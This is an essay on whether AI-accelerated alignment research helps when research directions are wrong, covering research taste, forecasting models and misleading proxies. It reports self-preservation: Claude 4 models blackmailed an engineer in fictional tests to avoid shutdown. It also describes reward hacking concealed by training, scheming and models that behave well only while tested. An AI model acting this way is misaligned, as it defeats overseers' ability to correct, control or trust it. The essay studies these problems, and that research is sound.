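# Whether faster research labor helps AI alignment when the research directions are wrong

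## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Researchers train models, test them for bad behavior and look for methods that will keep working as models grow more capable. Many chatbot users have seen some of the failures they study, such as sycophancy, in which a model gives way to a user's mistaken opinion, or confident answers about things the model does not know. Other failures, such as deception and reward hacking, matter more once AI systems work unattended. In reward hacking, a model exploits the measure of its success instead of doing the task.

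The hardest part of the alignment problem is aligning systems that outperform people. In 2022, OpenAI's main technique was to train models on human feedback about their answers. This requires people who can tell good answers from bad ones, which becomes more difficult as the tasks get harder. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu described this difficulty in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) and wrote that there was no known solution that would scale indefinitely.

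Several AI developers now plan to hand much of this research to AI. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives as reasons that the work may be enormous and the time short, while human researchers are slow and scarce. Time may be short partly because AI agents that can do research will also speed up the development of stronger AI, and alignment work done only by humans would fall behind.

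In 2022, Leike proposed that people only need to build an AI system that is as good at alignment research as top human experts and aligned well enough for people to rely on its work. That system, he argued, could then help solve the rest of the alignment problem. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes OpenAI's plan that year for a new team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to align superintelligent AI within four years.

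Leike has since moved to Anthropic, where he pursues the same goal. The argument for it, which Leike (2026) restates in *Alignment is not solved*, is that if human researchers could work out how to align a superintelligence, then an automated researcher of the same ability could too. This argument depends on the AI matching the best human researchers at choosing problems, as well as working faster. So far, developers' AIs are stronger at some parts of research than others. By January 2026, Leike reports, Anthropic's model Claude was writing almost all of the alignment team's research code and doing most of the reading of model transcripts. In an informal poll, the team's managers said they would rather lose 10 to 25 percent of their headcount than their AI assistants. Anthropic researchers have also built what Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, call an automated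 alignment researcher, or AAR, which is an AI agent that proposes ideas, runs experiments and iterates on an alignment problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that such an agent costs roughly $4 an hour in model usage, while they pay their human researchers $150.

Research labor is becoming faster. How much does this help AI alignment if the AI agents doing it, or the people directing them, pick the wrong things to work on?

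### Labor and direction

Research labor is the work done after someone has set a research direction: coding, running experiments, analyzing the results, and writing them up. A research direction is a problem together with a general approach to it. For example, detecting when language models lie by reading their internal activity is a direction, and training one classifier on one layer of one model is labor within it.

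A finer division helps because AI is taking over some research tasks faster than others. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Demitri Africa (2026) identifies five properties that govern how soon AI can do a task: how easily someone can verify the output, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists for it, and how many fields of knowledge it draws together. These properties tend to occur in clusters, which Africa uses to define four categories of research task.

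Specified execution covers tasks with a complete brief. An example in alignment is training a sparse autoencoder on a given layer with given settings. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that splits a network's internal activity into components a person may be able to interpret. In March 2026 Africa expected near-full automation of most specified execution tasks within six to twelve months. Open-ended technical work covers tasks where the brief is incomplete but the methods of the field still apply, such as working out what one of the autoencoder's components represents.

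Formalization turns a vague concern into a precise question. For example, alignment researchers have long worried about "deceptive alignment", which is roughly when a model behaves well in training but has aims it would act on later. Formalizing this concern means defining it precisely enough that someone could write a test for it and be confident the test measures the right thing. Strategic judgment, the last category, means deciding whether a direction is worth pursuing and where the field should put its effort. An example is judging whether a proposed scheme for automating alignment research would work under conditions that make its results useful.

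Africa claims that formalization and strategic judgment, not execution, are now the bottleneck in alignment research. In three of five research agendas that Africa's team follows, researchers explicitly report that they have not found the right precise questions. Africa expects AI to help with formalization as a sparring partner, with perhaps a twofold gain but no step change within 18 months. Africa suspects that strategic judgment will be the last part of the work to be automated.

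This is informed opinion more than measurement. Africa calls the quantitative evidence on formalization thin, and the case about strategic judgment rests mostly on what nobody has yet claimed an AI can do. Forecasts in this area also go out of date quickly. As one gauge of open-ended technical work, Africa cited FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, where the best score on the top tier had risen from about 10 percent to 37.5 percent in a few months. A mathematics score does not establish whether a model can pick a good alignment question, but Africa allows that good judgment might come from ordinary reasoning and search, in which case it could arrive suddenly.

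Leike says of the same job that decisions calling for judgment take up only a very small fraction of the time spent on alignment research. Both accounts can be true, because a choice of direction may take an afternoon and commit a team for a year. The time spent on a decision is therefore a poor measure of its effect on the outcome.

Labor and direction are also harder to separate than the four categories suggest. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that automated red teaming, in which an agent attacks a model to expose bad behavior, looks like execution, yet the agent must decide which behaviors to look for and how to interpret what it finds. Research labor involves many small choices like these, but the large choices about which problem to work on and which general approach to take determine whether a direction is right or wrong.

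### Taste, and tasks without an answer key

Research taste is the ability to judge, before the results are in, which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. People sometimes use the term for different parts of this ability. *Research Taste Exercises* (Olah, 2021) describes it as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) defines it as an intuitive sense of which ideas might work, which is closer to choosing well among approaches to a given problem.

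Strategic taste is skill at choosing a research problem, and tactical taste is skill at choosing the next step within it. Deciding to study lying in language models, instead of sycophancy or jailbreaks, takes strategic taste. Deciding which layer of the network to examine next, or whether an odd result deserves another week, takes tactical taste. A researcher with plenty of tactical taste but little strategic taste will make steady, clever progress on a problem that does not matter. Strategic taste also develops more slowly. Researchers often see the result of a tactical choice within days, but they may need months or years to find out whether a problem was worth choosing, and in that time they choose few others to learn from.

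Research tasks also differ in how easily their results can be checked. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is correct. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Bowkis and colleagues, who take the distinction from earlier work by Leike, treat it as a spectrum. They also separate fuzziness from difficulty. Telling whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy, since nobody can write down exact rules for it, but people do it easily. The troublesome tasks are the fuzzy ones on which people make systematic errors of judgment, and Bowkis and colleagues include steering a body of research among them.

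Crispness is a property of a task and does not depend on the value of the research direction the task serves. Code for a pointless experiment either runs correctly or does not, just like code for a good one. An agent can therefore complete many crisp tasks, each checked and correct, while pursuing a direction that nobody should have chosen.

Alignment research has a particular reason to mix the two kinds of task. Researchers want to know whether a powerful system will misbehave once people depend on it, but they cannot safely find out by letting it try, so they measure a proxy, something observable that stands in for the property they care about. Leike describes the proxy that Anthropic's alignment team relied on most at the start of 2026. An auditing agent tries to get the model to misbehave in a scenario such as an imminent shutdown that it can avert only by harming people, and a separate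 model then grades the transcript. Leike calls this the best alignment metric available but also very imperfect. Running the audit and computing the score is a nearly crisp task, but deciding what to infer from the score about a much more capable successor is among the fuzziest in the field.

### How a direction can be wrong

A dead end is a wrong direction that fails by its own measure of success. A misdirected success is a wrong direction that succeeds by its own measure but does not bear on the problem it was meant to solve.

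Suppose a team wants a lie detector for language models. The team defines a lie as a statement that conflicts with what the model internally represents as true. They train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and labels each answer honest or dishonest. To get data, they have the model answer 2,000 questions, half truthfully and half falsely on instruction. They train the probe on 1,600 answers and keep the other 400 for testing.

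In one version of the story, the probe labels 208 of the 400 correctly, when random guessing would get about 200. The researchers try other layers, then a larger probe, then more data, and the score doesn't change. If the approach cannot work, they are in a dead end. They have lost some months, but they can see from the score that the approach isn't working.

In another version, the probe gets 388 of the 400 held-back answers right, but this is misdirected success. When instructed to lie, this model hedges, over-explains and insists on its own sincerity. The probe has learned to detect that phrasing, and the researchers haven't noticed. Testing on held-back answers didn't reveal the problem because those lies came from the same instruction and were phrased the same way. If a model lied in an even tone, the detector would report honesty every time.

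A careful team can't easily avoid this by testing on the real thing, which for a lie detector is a capable system that lies for its own purposes in a setting where the lies could do damage. The forum post *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes the resulting trade-off. At one end, researchers rely entirely on proxies that are safe to study but may not track what they care about, as with experiments in a petri dish. Lies told on instruction are one such proxy.

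The two versions differ most in what the team can learn from its own results. A score of 208 can be a visible failure, meaning a result that lets researchers recognize a wrong direction in time to change course, although a stubborn team could blame the data for years. A score of 388 gives no sign of a problem. To discover the mistake, somebody has to think of calm lies and build a new test that contains them. Agents that worked ten times as fast would help the first team get its bad result sooner, but they would help the second team raise its score to 395 without revealing the mistake.

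A score may also be low because the team tried a sound direction too early. Perhaps the model was too small to keep any stable internal record of what is true, and the same probe would work well on a model built two years later. The 208 would be the same in either case. This happened with automated alignment research itself. OpenAI wrote in its 2022 plan that its language models could become alignment research assistants but "aren't sufficiently capable yet", and it chose to start anyway. Anyone who had judged the idea then by the research those models could produce would have called it a dead end. Less than four years later, a system based on a later version of the idea was writing nearly all of one team's code. A visible failure is therefore evidence about a direction at a particular date, and researchers who treat it as final will sometimes abandon a direction that only needed better models.

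There are two opposing views on how useful cheap research labor is when research directions are poorly chosen. Anthropic suggests that volume can make up for poor choices, since agents able to run very many cheap experiments might find by brute force what a researcher with excellent taste would have found by choosing experiments well. Bowkis and colleagues argue that volume makes the problem worse, since more research contains more mistakes in total and leaves hurried human reviewers less likely to catch them.

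## What formal models say about labor and direction

Anthropic hopes that a large volume of research can replace judgment, while Bowkis and colleagues fear that it multiplies mistakes. Both could be right, under different conditions. A small calculation with invented numbers shows which conditions matter.

### A search among ten directions

Suppose a research team has ten possible directions. Exactly one works, the team has no idea which, and testing each one takes a year. If every wrong direction fails visibly, the team can test them one at a time until it finds the right one. The right one is equally likely to be anywhere in the order, so the search takes 5.5 years on average.

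If ten times the labor makes each test ten times as fast, the team's average search falls to 0.55 years. A team with ordinary labor but better judgment might try the right direction first in half of its searches and otherwise place it at random among the other nine spots. The first half of those searches would take one year each and the rest six on average, so the overall average would be 3.5 years. A team that tests fast enough therefore has little need to choose well, as long as failures are visible.

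This changes if a wrong direction can pass for a success. Let q be the probability that a wrong direction fails visibly. Otherwise the team takes it for a success and stops looking, as the builders of the flawed lie detector might have done. If the right direction is third on the list, the team reaches it only when the two before it both fail visibly, which happens with probability q². Averaging over all ten places gives the chance that the team ends on the right direction:

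(1 − q^10) / (10 × (1 − q))

This formula does not include the amount of labor. With ten times the labor, the team reaches its answer in a tenth of the time, but the answer is just as likely to be wrong. Better judgment does raise the chance that the answer is right.

| q | Ends on the right direction, random order | Ends on the right direction, better judgment | Average search, random order | Same search, tenfold labor |
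|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 5.5 years | 0.55 years |
| 0.8 | 45% | 69% | 3.2 years | 0.32 years |
| 0.5 | 20% | 56% | 1.8 years | 0.18 years |

When failures are harder to see, teams search for less time because they stop at their first false success. Ranking teams by how soon they announce a solution would therefore put them in exactly the wrong order.

Labor can still help if the team spends it on checks that raise q. With ten times the labor, the team could run five different tests on each direction and still finish each direction in half a year. If each test independently catches half of the wrong directions, q rises from 0.5 to about 0.97, and the chance of ending on the right direction rises from 20% to about 87%. The gain is smaller if the tests share a flaw. For example, if all five tests of a lie detector use lies told on instruction, a bad detector that passes one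 would pass them all.

The extra labor might also come as ten teams working at the old pace, which would get through the whole list in one year. At q = 0.5 they would report 5.5 successes on average. Picking one of these at random gives the same 20% chance as before, but if the teams know that only one direction can work, they can infer from several successes that their tests are too easy to pass. A team that stops at its first success would not learn this. Real researchers seldom know how many directions can work, so several successes would be weaker evidence in practice.

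The team does worse if the right direction is not on its list of ten. Ordering the list better then doesn't help, and the best outcome is for all ten directions to fail visibly, so that the team knows to look elsewhere. This happens with probability q^10, which is 11% at q = 0.8 and about 0.1% at q = 0.5. Otherwise, the team adopts a wrong direction. Faster labor might help lengthen the list, though AI agents working in parallel tend to converge on the same ideas.

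In the example, the right direction always passes its test, which is optimistic. In reality, a sound direction would fail if the team tried it too early, and the team would then rule it out.

### Amdahl's law

Even if every failure is visible, tenfold labor rarely makes research ten times as fast, because labor is only part of the work. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point about parallel computers in the 1960s. If a fraction s of a job stays at its old speed and the rest goes k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

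1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose that choosing directions takes 20% of a team's time and nothing speeds it up. Tenfold labor cuts the rest of the work from 80% to 8% of the original time, so the whole project takes 28% as long, a speedup of about 3.6. Unlimited labor would give a speedup of 5. With tenfold labor, choosing directions takes up 71% of the team's time, so anyone who wants to save more time will be tempted to choose faster.

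Leike's remark that judgment takes only a very small fraction of the time in alignment research suggests a much higher ceiling. If the fraction is 2%, tenfold labor gives a speedup of about 8.5, and unlimited labor a speedup of 50. But Amdahl's law measures only time, not how judgment affects the chance of success. In the ten-direction example, choosing takes no time, yet at q = 0.5 it changes whether the team succeeds 20% or 56% of the time.

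### The AI Futures Model

Forecasters who study how AI will speed up AI development have tried to quantify research taste. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, presented the AI Futures Model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The model covers capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, but not research on making them safe.

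In the model, AI first takes over a company's coding and later its research taste. The forecasters use "taste" for skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results, so a single number covers both strategic and tactical taste. They think that if AI research starts to accelerate itself, better taste will be the main cause. Extra coding helps less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments.

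Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, talked the model through with members of the team and wrote out its equations in a comment on their post. The central one is a product:

research effort = taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput depends on coding labor and computing power, with diminishing returns to both. Coding labor enters as roughly its square root, so four times as many coders count as about twice the labor. Labor and computing power also complement each other, so unlimited coding labor with a fixed supply of computing power would speed up research by only a finite factor. The forecasters' 90% interval for that factor runs from 2 to 201. Research taste multiplies throughput, so a company that doubles its taste doubles its research effort with the same coders and computing power.

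Research effort then improves software efficiency, S, which measures how much capability a company gets out of a given amount of computing power:

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × research effort

Dividing both sides by S gives its growth rate, which is research effort divided by S^β. If β is above zero, the same effort therefore produces slower growth as S rises. The difficulty exponent β represents ideas getting harder to find, which economists have also measured in other fields as falling research productivity. At the model's median value of about 0.315, a company needs 24% more research effort after each doubling of S to keep S growing at the same rate. The equation follows a law of idea production that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives a version with a second exponent, applied to effort, so doubling the effort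 may not double the progress.

The forecasters measure taste relative to human researchers. The median researcher at a company scores 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, scores 3.7, meaning that each experiment they select is worth 3.7 times as much as one selected by the median researcher. Taste grows exponentially with standard deviations throughout the scale. An AI's taste improves by a fixed number of standard deviations each time its effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) increases tenfold.

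The evidence behind this scale is thin. The forecasters estimated how fast AIs climb it from how quickly AIs had passed through the human range on various metrics. Their evidence for its exponential shape was a survey with 12 responses. The results fit that shape well, but one of the forecasters advised taking them with "a huge grain of salt". The formula implies that a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas 50 times as good, and Kwa doubted that anyone could know whether this is true. The reply was that the full model limits taste, and that the exponential is a good approximation around the human range.

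In the forecasters' model, better taste alone could make progress accelerate. Better taste raises S, a higher S makes the AI more capable, and a more capable AI has better taste. But ideas also get harder to find, which works against this loop. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles once. With computing power fixed, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m − β), so progress accelerates if m is greater than β. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity.

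In the median case, m is about 0.248, which is less than β, so each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before, or about 20% longer. But the uncertainty is wide, and in 38% of simulations the doublings get faster.

These figures are sensitive to how quickly AI taste improves. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) has since measured this by giving AI models and human experts the same AI research problems. A separate agent did all the coding, so the participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A participant who reached the best expert's score in half the experiment time counted as having twice the taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn replaced Kokotajlo's August 2026 estimate in the AI Futures Model with their measured rate of improvement, the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. The forecasters' own *Q2.5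 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved their timelines only slightly earlier.

The 88% assumes that strategic taste, the skill of choosing problems, improves at the same rate as tactical taste. Jaffe and Sherburn had to make this assumption to use TasteVal's result in the model, because the benchmark gave participants a fixed problem and so measured only tactical taste. They note that their forecast is an upper bound if strategic taste improves more slowly.

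The model also averages taste in a way that obscures how much the choice of direction matters. A company's taste is the mean over its researchers, after AIs have replaced everyone they can outperform. Under this rule, the top 0.3% of researchers contribute about 1% of the total. Kwa objected that they probably contribute much more, because they can set directions for everyone else. One of the forecasters answered that the team had meant to replace the mean but ran out of time. A mean would suit a company where all researchers pick their own experiments, but when one person sends hundreds of agents in a single direction, that person's judgment, including any mistakes, affects all of the agents' work.

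### Models that leave taste out

Two months later, Kwa published a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has 8 parameters instead of 33, and none represents research taste. Kwa thinks early research taste is continuous with the planning involved in coding, and ignores its later growth to superhuman levels.

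Amdahl's law sits at the center of this model. AI does a fraction f of research tasks so fast that they take no time, and people divide themselves among the tasks that remain. The remaining tasks then get 1/(1 − f) times as much human labor as before. Kwa guessed that f was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, so that AI was multiplying effective labor by 1.33 to 2. Software efficiency grows according to

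dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

where L is human labor and C is computing power. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to each. With the ranges Kwa chose for them, ten times the labor on the same computing power multiplies research output by only about 1.25 to 2.2.

Even so, Kwa's median forecast is that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032, and in most simulations research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. The growth comes from computing power and automation rising together. Kwa concludes that the main results of the AI Futures Model are fairly robust to simplification, and that developers do not need superhuman taste to reach very powerful AI on this schedule.

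Kwa's model leaves out research taste, so its results are not evidence that direction matters little. In its equation every unit of research raises S, and the AI Futures Model differs only in letting some units raise S more than others. Neither equation has a term for research that succeeds on its own measure but contributes nothing. Economists have not settled the question yet either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists research taste among the subjects for future work.

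Extra labor can also run out of things to do within a single direction. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging fruit. In a forum version of the note, *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026), they estimate from what they call a very loose reading of the evidence that the agents of March 2026 could advance an optimization problem by about a month of professional effort, after which further progress required a stronger model or better tools around it. Although one agent could match one person, two agents could not match two people. On this account, extra labor advances each direction once, by a limited amount. That favors spreading the labor over many directions, which again requires telling the good ones from the bad.

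### What carries over to alignment

In capabilities research, a company can often tell whether a direction is working by training a model with the new method and checking whether it reaches the old score with less computing power. Some methods work on small models but do worse than expected on large ones, and the company finds this out when it trains the large model. In terms of the ten-direction example, q is fairly close to 1.

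Alignment research has no equivalent of S. Bowkis and colleagues describe a program in which each generation of agents works with human researchers to align the next. Its final product is an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (appearing to cooperate while pursuing its own aims). The estimate is useful if it is well calibrated. Running ten times as many experiments would not necessarily improve it, and a reassuring but mistaken result would wrongly raise it.

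Progress in alignment, too, is probably the product of taste and throughput, so labor is worth less when it goes into a badly chosen problem, however much of it there is. Diminishing returns to labor should also apply, at least where experiments require training large models. Lifland points out that a company with a vast supply of labor can shift toward research that needs less computing power. Theoretical alignment work is an obvious candidate, so abundant labor may change which directions are worth choosing as well as how fast each one progresses.

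The scale for taste carries over less well to alignment. In the AI Futures Model, even the worst researcher adds something to S, and poor taste only slows progress. In alignment, a misdirected success can do harm by ending a search that should have continued, or by persuading a company to release a system it should have held back. If taste is a multiplier, it should be able to take negative values.

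TasteVal gives a hint of what happens when researchers cannot see a score. On four of their tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring function from two models and told them only that a score existed. The stronger model's efficiency in using experiment time fell from 1.12 times that of the best human expert to 0.54 times, and the weaker model's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, the drops were not statistically significant, and people might have lost as much, since the human experts never attempted the hidden-score version. In almost every run, the models built their own tests. The stronger model often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden test. The weaker one mostly reused its own training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the real ones poorly.

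Even this variant is easier than alignment research, because Jaffe and Sherburn had a hidden correct score and could tell afterward which of the tests the models wrote had been misleading. A team that builds its own measure of honesty has no such score to compare it with.

### Taste that wears away

The AI Futures Model assumes that research taste comes with greater AI capability. In a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Oliver Sourbut objects that taste is a learned feel for which experiments will be informative. Sourbut argues that researchers get it by running experiments and seeing what happens, or from others who have, and that reading every textbook and interviewing every expert would give an AI only a one-time head start.

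Taste is then a stock that experiments add to, at a rate that depends on how many the researcher runs and how much they learn from each. It also declines as the field moves on, because researchers' experience fits the new problems less and less well, until they are back to trial and error. Extra thinking time can partly make up for this, but Sourbut tentatively expects its benefits to fall off sharply until new results arrive.

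Sourbut gives no equation, but a simple model illustrates the idea. Suppose each experiment adds the same amount to a team's taste, and the team loses a fixed fraction of its taste each time the field moves a certain distance. If research becomes ten times as fast and the field also moves ten times as fast, the team learns ten times as quickly, but its experience goes out of date ten times as quickly, so its taste settles at the same level as before. To raise that level, the team has to learn more from each experiment or learn things that stay true for longer.

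Alignment researchers could be in a worse position, because capabilities researchers cause much of the change by building new models that alignment researchers then have to understand. In this simple version, if AI made capabilities research ten times as fast and alignment experiments only three times as fast, the taste of alignment researchers would settle at less than a third of its former level.

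Hidden failures would also harm later research, because a team learns from a failed experiment only if it knows the experiment failed. The builders of the flawed lie detector would become more confident in their methods and carry that confidence into the next project. In the ten-direction example, a low q spoils one search, but if taste grows out of experience, it also makes the next choice of direction worse.

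How much this matters depends on how fast taste becomes outdated, which Sourbut lists as an open question. A researcher who has learned to distrust tests that resemble the training data can apply that lesson to almost any model, but a feel for which settings work on one model may be useless a year later. Sourbut's account also overlaps somewhat with the AI Futures Model, since a more capable AI may learn more from each experiment.

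### Researchers who do not add up

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that more alignment researchers would help much, even if they were all good. He thinks they do not "stack", so quadrupling a team of highly skilled people would not get the job done in about a quarter of the time. In his view, a researcher with the vision to open a promising direction starts a new one and does not speed up the others. Soares names five such researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and sees almost no overlap between their programs.

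Soares's explanation is that there are very many possible approaches, and few people have an intuition that guides them to useful ones. Two people with such an intuition will probably pursue different approaches. Soares tried several ways of getting research leaders to work in the same direction and failed, but says others might succeed.

Soares illustrates the worry with a toy model in which every visionary's approach would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of study. Adding visionaries saves no time, because the solution still arrives 30 years after the first visionary began. Alignment needs serial time, in which each step has to wait for the one before.

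Soares admits that real paths differ in length, so more people would save some time. If a path is equally likely to take any length of time from 10 to 50 years, a single visionary needs 30 years on average, the fastest of five needs about 17, and the fastest of ten about 14. Adding more people after that saves little, since no path is shorter than 10 years. This assumes that every path leads to a solution and that everyone recognizes the solution. If some directions are wrong and their failures go unnoticed, the first apparent solution may well be wrong.

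The case rests on one person's observation of human researchers in a small field. AI agents could weaken it in two ways. Copies of one model share the same intuitions, so they may find it easier to work in one direction, though they also share the same blind spots. Agents can also be faster as well as more numerous, and speed shortens serial work. In the ten-direction example, ten teams at the old pace need a year to find the right direction, while a single team at ten times the pace needs 0.55 years on average.

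Faster labor can still speed up research only up to a limit. Soares estimates that helpers and operational support can make a visionary about twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, a maximum speedup of two means that half of the work is the visionary's own thinking, which faster coding and experiments do not speed up. An AI that could do that thinking would remove the limit, but it would need strategic taste, which TasteVal does not measure.

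Some steps also take time for reasons other than labor. According to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, limits on how much work can be done in parallel could delay runaway progress even after AI takes over research and development. In alignment research, if a direction needs a model that nobody has built yet, as OpenAI's plan for AI research assistants did in 2022, a team of AI agents will reach that point sooner but then have to wait for the model.

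## Whether a wrong direction would be noticed

In the ten-direction example, the value of faster labor depended on how often wrong directions fail visibly, and that figure was assumed. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give reasons to think that the true figure is low in alignment research and that automation will lower it further.

They set aside the possibility that AI agents sabotage the research, and the possibility that everyone fails to find a way to align the next model and knows it. Their concern is a research program that fails while the people running it are confident that it has succeeded. The argument has four premises:

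1. Researchers cannot directly measure whether an advanced AI is aligned, so they study proxies.
2. Deciding what the results imply, and combining many of them into one estimate of risk, are fuzzy tasks on which people make systematic errors.
3. Other sciences correct such errors through further tests, but in alignment the test that exposes an error may be the deployment of a dangerous system.
4. Errors in AI-generated research will be harder to spot than errors in human research.

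If all four hold, honest agents and diligent reviewers could together build a convincing case for releasing an unsafe model. Carlsmith answered much of this argument in an essay published in April 2025, a year before the paper.

### What a proxy can establish

Proxies for alignment include honesty tests, probes of a model's internal activity, and experiments on models that researchers have trained to misbehave. The dispute is over how much these proxies reveal about what a more capable model would do when it would benefit from misbehaving.

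Carlsmith accepts that nobody can safely test a superintelligence by giving it a real chance to take over. But people often make confident predictions about situations they have never tested. From what he knows of an acquaintance, he can be sure the man would not stab him if handed a butcher knife. Anyone who rejects this kind of indirect evidence about an AI therefore has to explain why real power would change its behavior in ways that evidence from situations where it has less power cannot predict.

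One possible reason a wrong direction would go unnoticed is that a capable AI may recognize a test and behave well until it is over. Carlsmith calls this a crucial problem, though he thinks experiments can help with it. A commenter who verifies AI in physical machines expressed a similar view in the forum discussion of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues. The commenter said that testers can measure how many of the relevant situations they have covered, which makes part of the judgment precise, and that the imprecise part mostly concerns cases where a system behaves differently because someone is measuring it. The commenter also conceded that good coverage does not establish whether a proxy has anything to do with alignment.

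Researchers who use AI agents for alignment work acknowledge these limits. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), in which agents worked on ten known kinds of misbehavior, describes its scores as only proxies for misalignment in deployment. The study did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### A success that a second test exposed

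Anthropic's attempt to stop its models from blackmailing people shows how a proxy can mislead. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, and related tests gave them chances to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the first attempted fix, which was to train on cases like the test.

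Researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misbehavior on the three tests fell from 22% to 15%. When they instead used transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. With roughly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

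However, this training did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, so its success on the original test was misdirected. It also made that test less useful as a warning, since a model could now pass it and still misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

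Kutasov and colleagues had more success training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. These conversations look much less like the test, because the AI has no dilemma of its own. But 3 million tokens (word fragments) of them reduced misbehavior on the test as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled it, and the resulting model also did better on an audit.

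This better approach could easily have seemed ineffective. As the last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate of misbehavior was 19%, barely below the original 22%. A team that had not thought of rewriting the answers might have dropped the advice conversations and kept the lookalike scenarios.

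The researchers noticed the misdirected success because they had kept a second test, an audit, out of training. They had reason to consult it because they believed the blackmail was a symptom of a broader fault that narrow training would not fix. But the audit is also a proxy. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out that Claude would act harmfully in scenarios their tests do not cover, so a fix that improved both scores but missed some other kind of misbehavior would have passed.

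### Judging what a result means

Bowkis and colleagues cite the history of science as evidence that people judge research badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that would carry light waves, despite a lack of evidence. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

One of the error-prone tasks described in the paper is steering a body of research, which includes judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. A laboratory that has chosen a wrong direction therefore cannot rely on a review to reveal the mistake, because the reviewers may make the same error of judgment.

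Carlsmith thinks this problem affects some alignment research much more than the rest. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a metric has improved. In normal science, such as biology, they ask fuzzier questions about what an experiment means, but new data and sometimes mathematics constrain the answers. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, they can only think and argue. He thinks humanity has a fairly strong record of evaluating normal science and a weak record of evaluating conceptual research.

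He regards much of alignment research as normal science. For example, researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code makes it misaligned more generally. They have also found that training a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning hides its reward hacking without removing it. Other researchers can repeat and vary these experiments and test rival explanations. Alignment researchers also have much better access to their subject than neuroscientists, who cannot freely inspect and rerun a brain.

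This is a good reason to trust researchers' findings about the models they study, but a weaker reason to trust their choice of direction. An experiment can show that one kind of training hides reward hacking, but deciding whether to spend the next year looking for a better kind takes research taste. Carlsmith acknowledges that a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to use, is also partly conceptual, because someone has to combine varied evidence into one assessment of risk. He also notes that experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it is unclear whose standard an "expert-level" automated researcher would have to meet.

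He expects reaching safe superintelligence to require conceptual research, but he is cautiously optimistic that building the first human-level automated alignment researcher will not require major advances that nobody can test. If he is right, humans could choose research directions mostly with the help of experiments until then.

### The assumptions behind an experiment

One reader of the essay objected that normal science depends more on conceptual work than Carlsmith's categories suggest. The reader had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. The lower figure seemed to come from measuring how quickly the chemicals disappeared from the gap between cells and assuming, without saying so, that reabsorption removed them. The reader believed most of them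 diffused away instead.

A scientist who trusted only experiments would repeat both measurements and get the same two numbers. More measurements by other methods might favor 10 milliseconds, but the 1-millisecond result would still be reproducible, and the scientist would probably conclude that biology is messy. The flawed lie detector would likewise get another excellent score if its builders reran their test.

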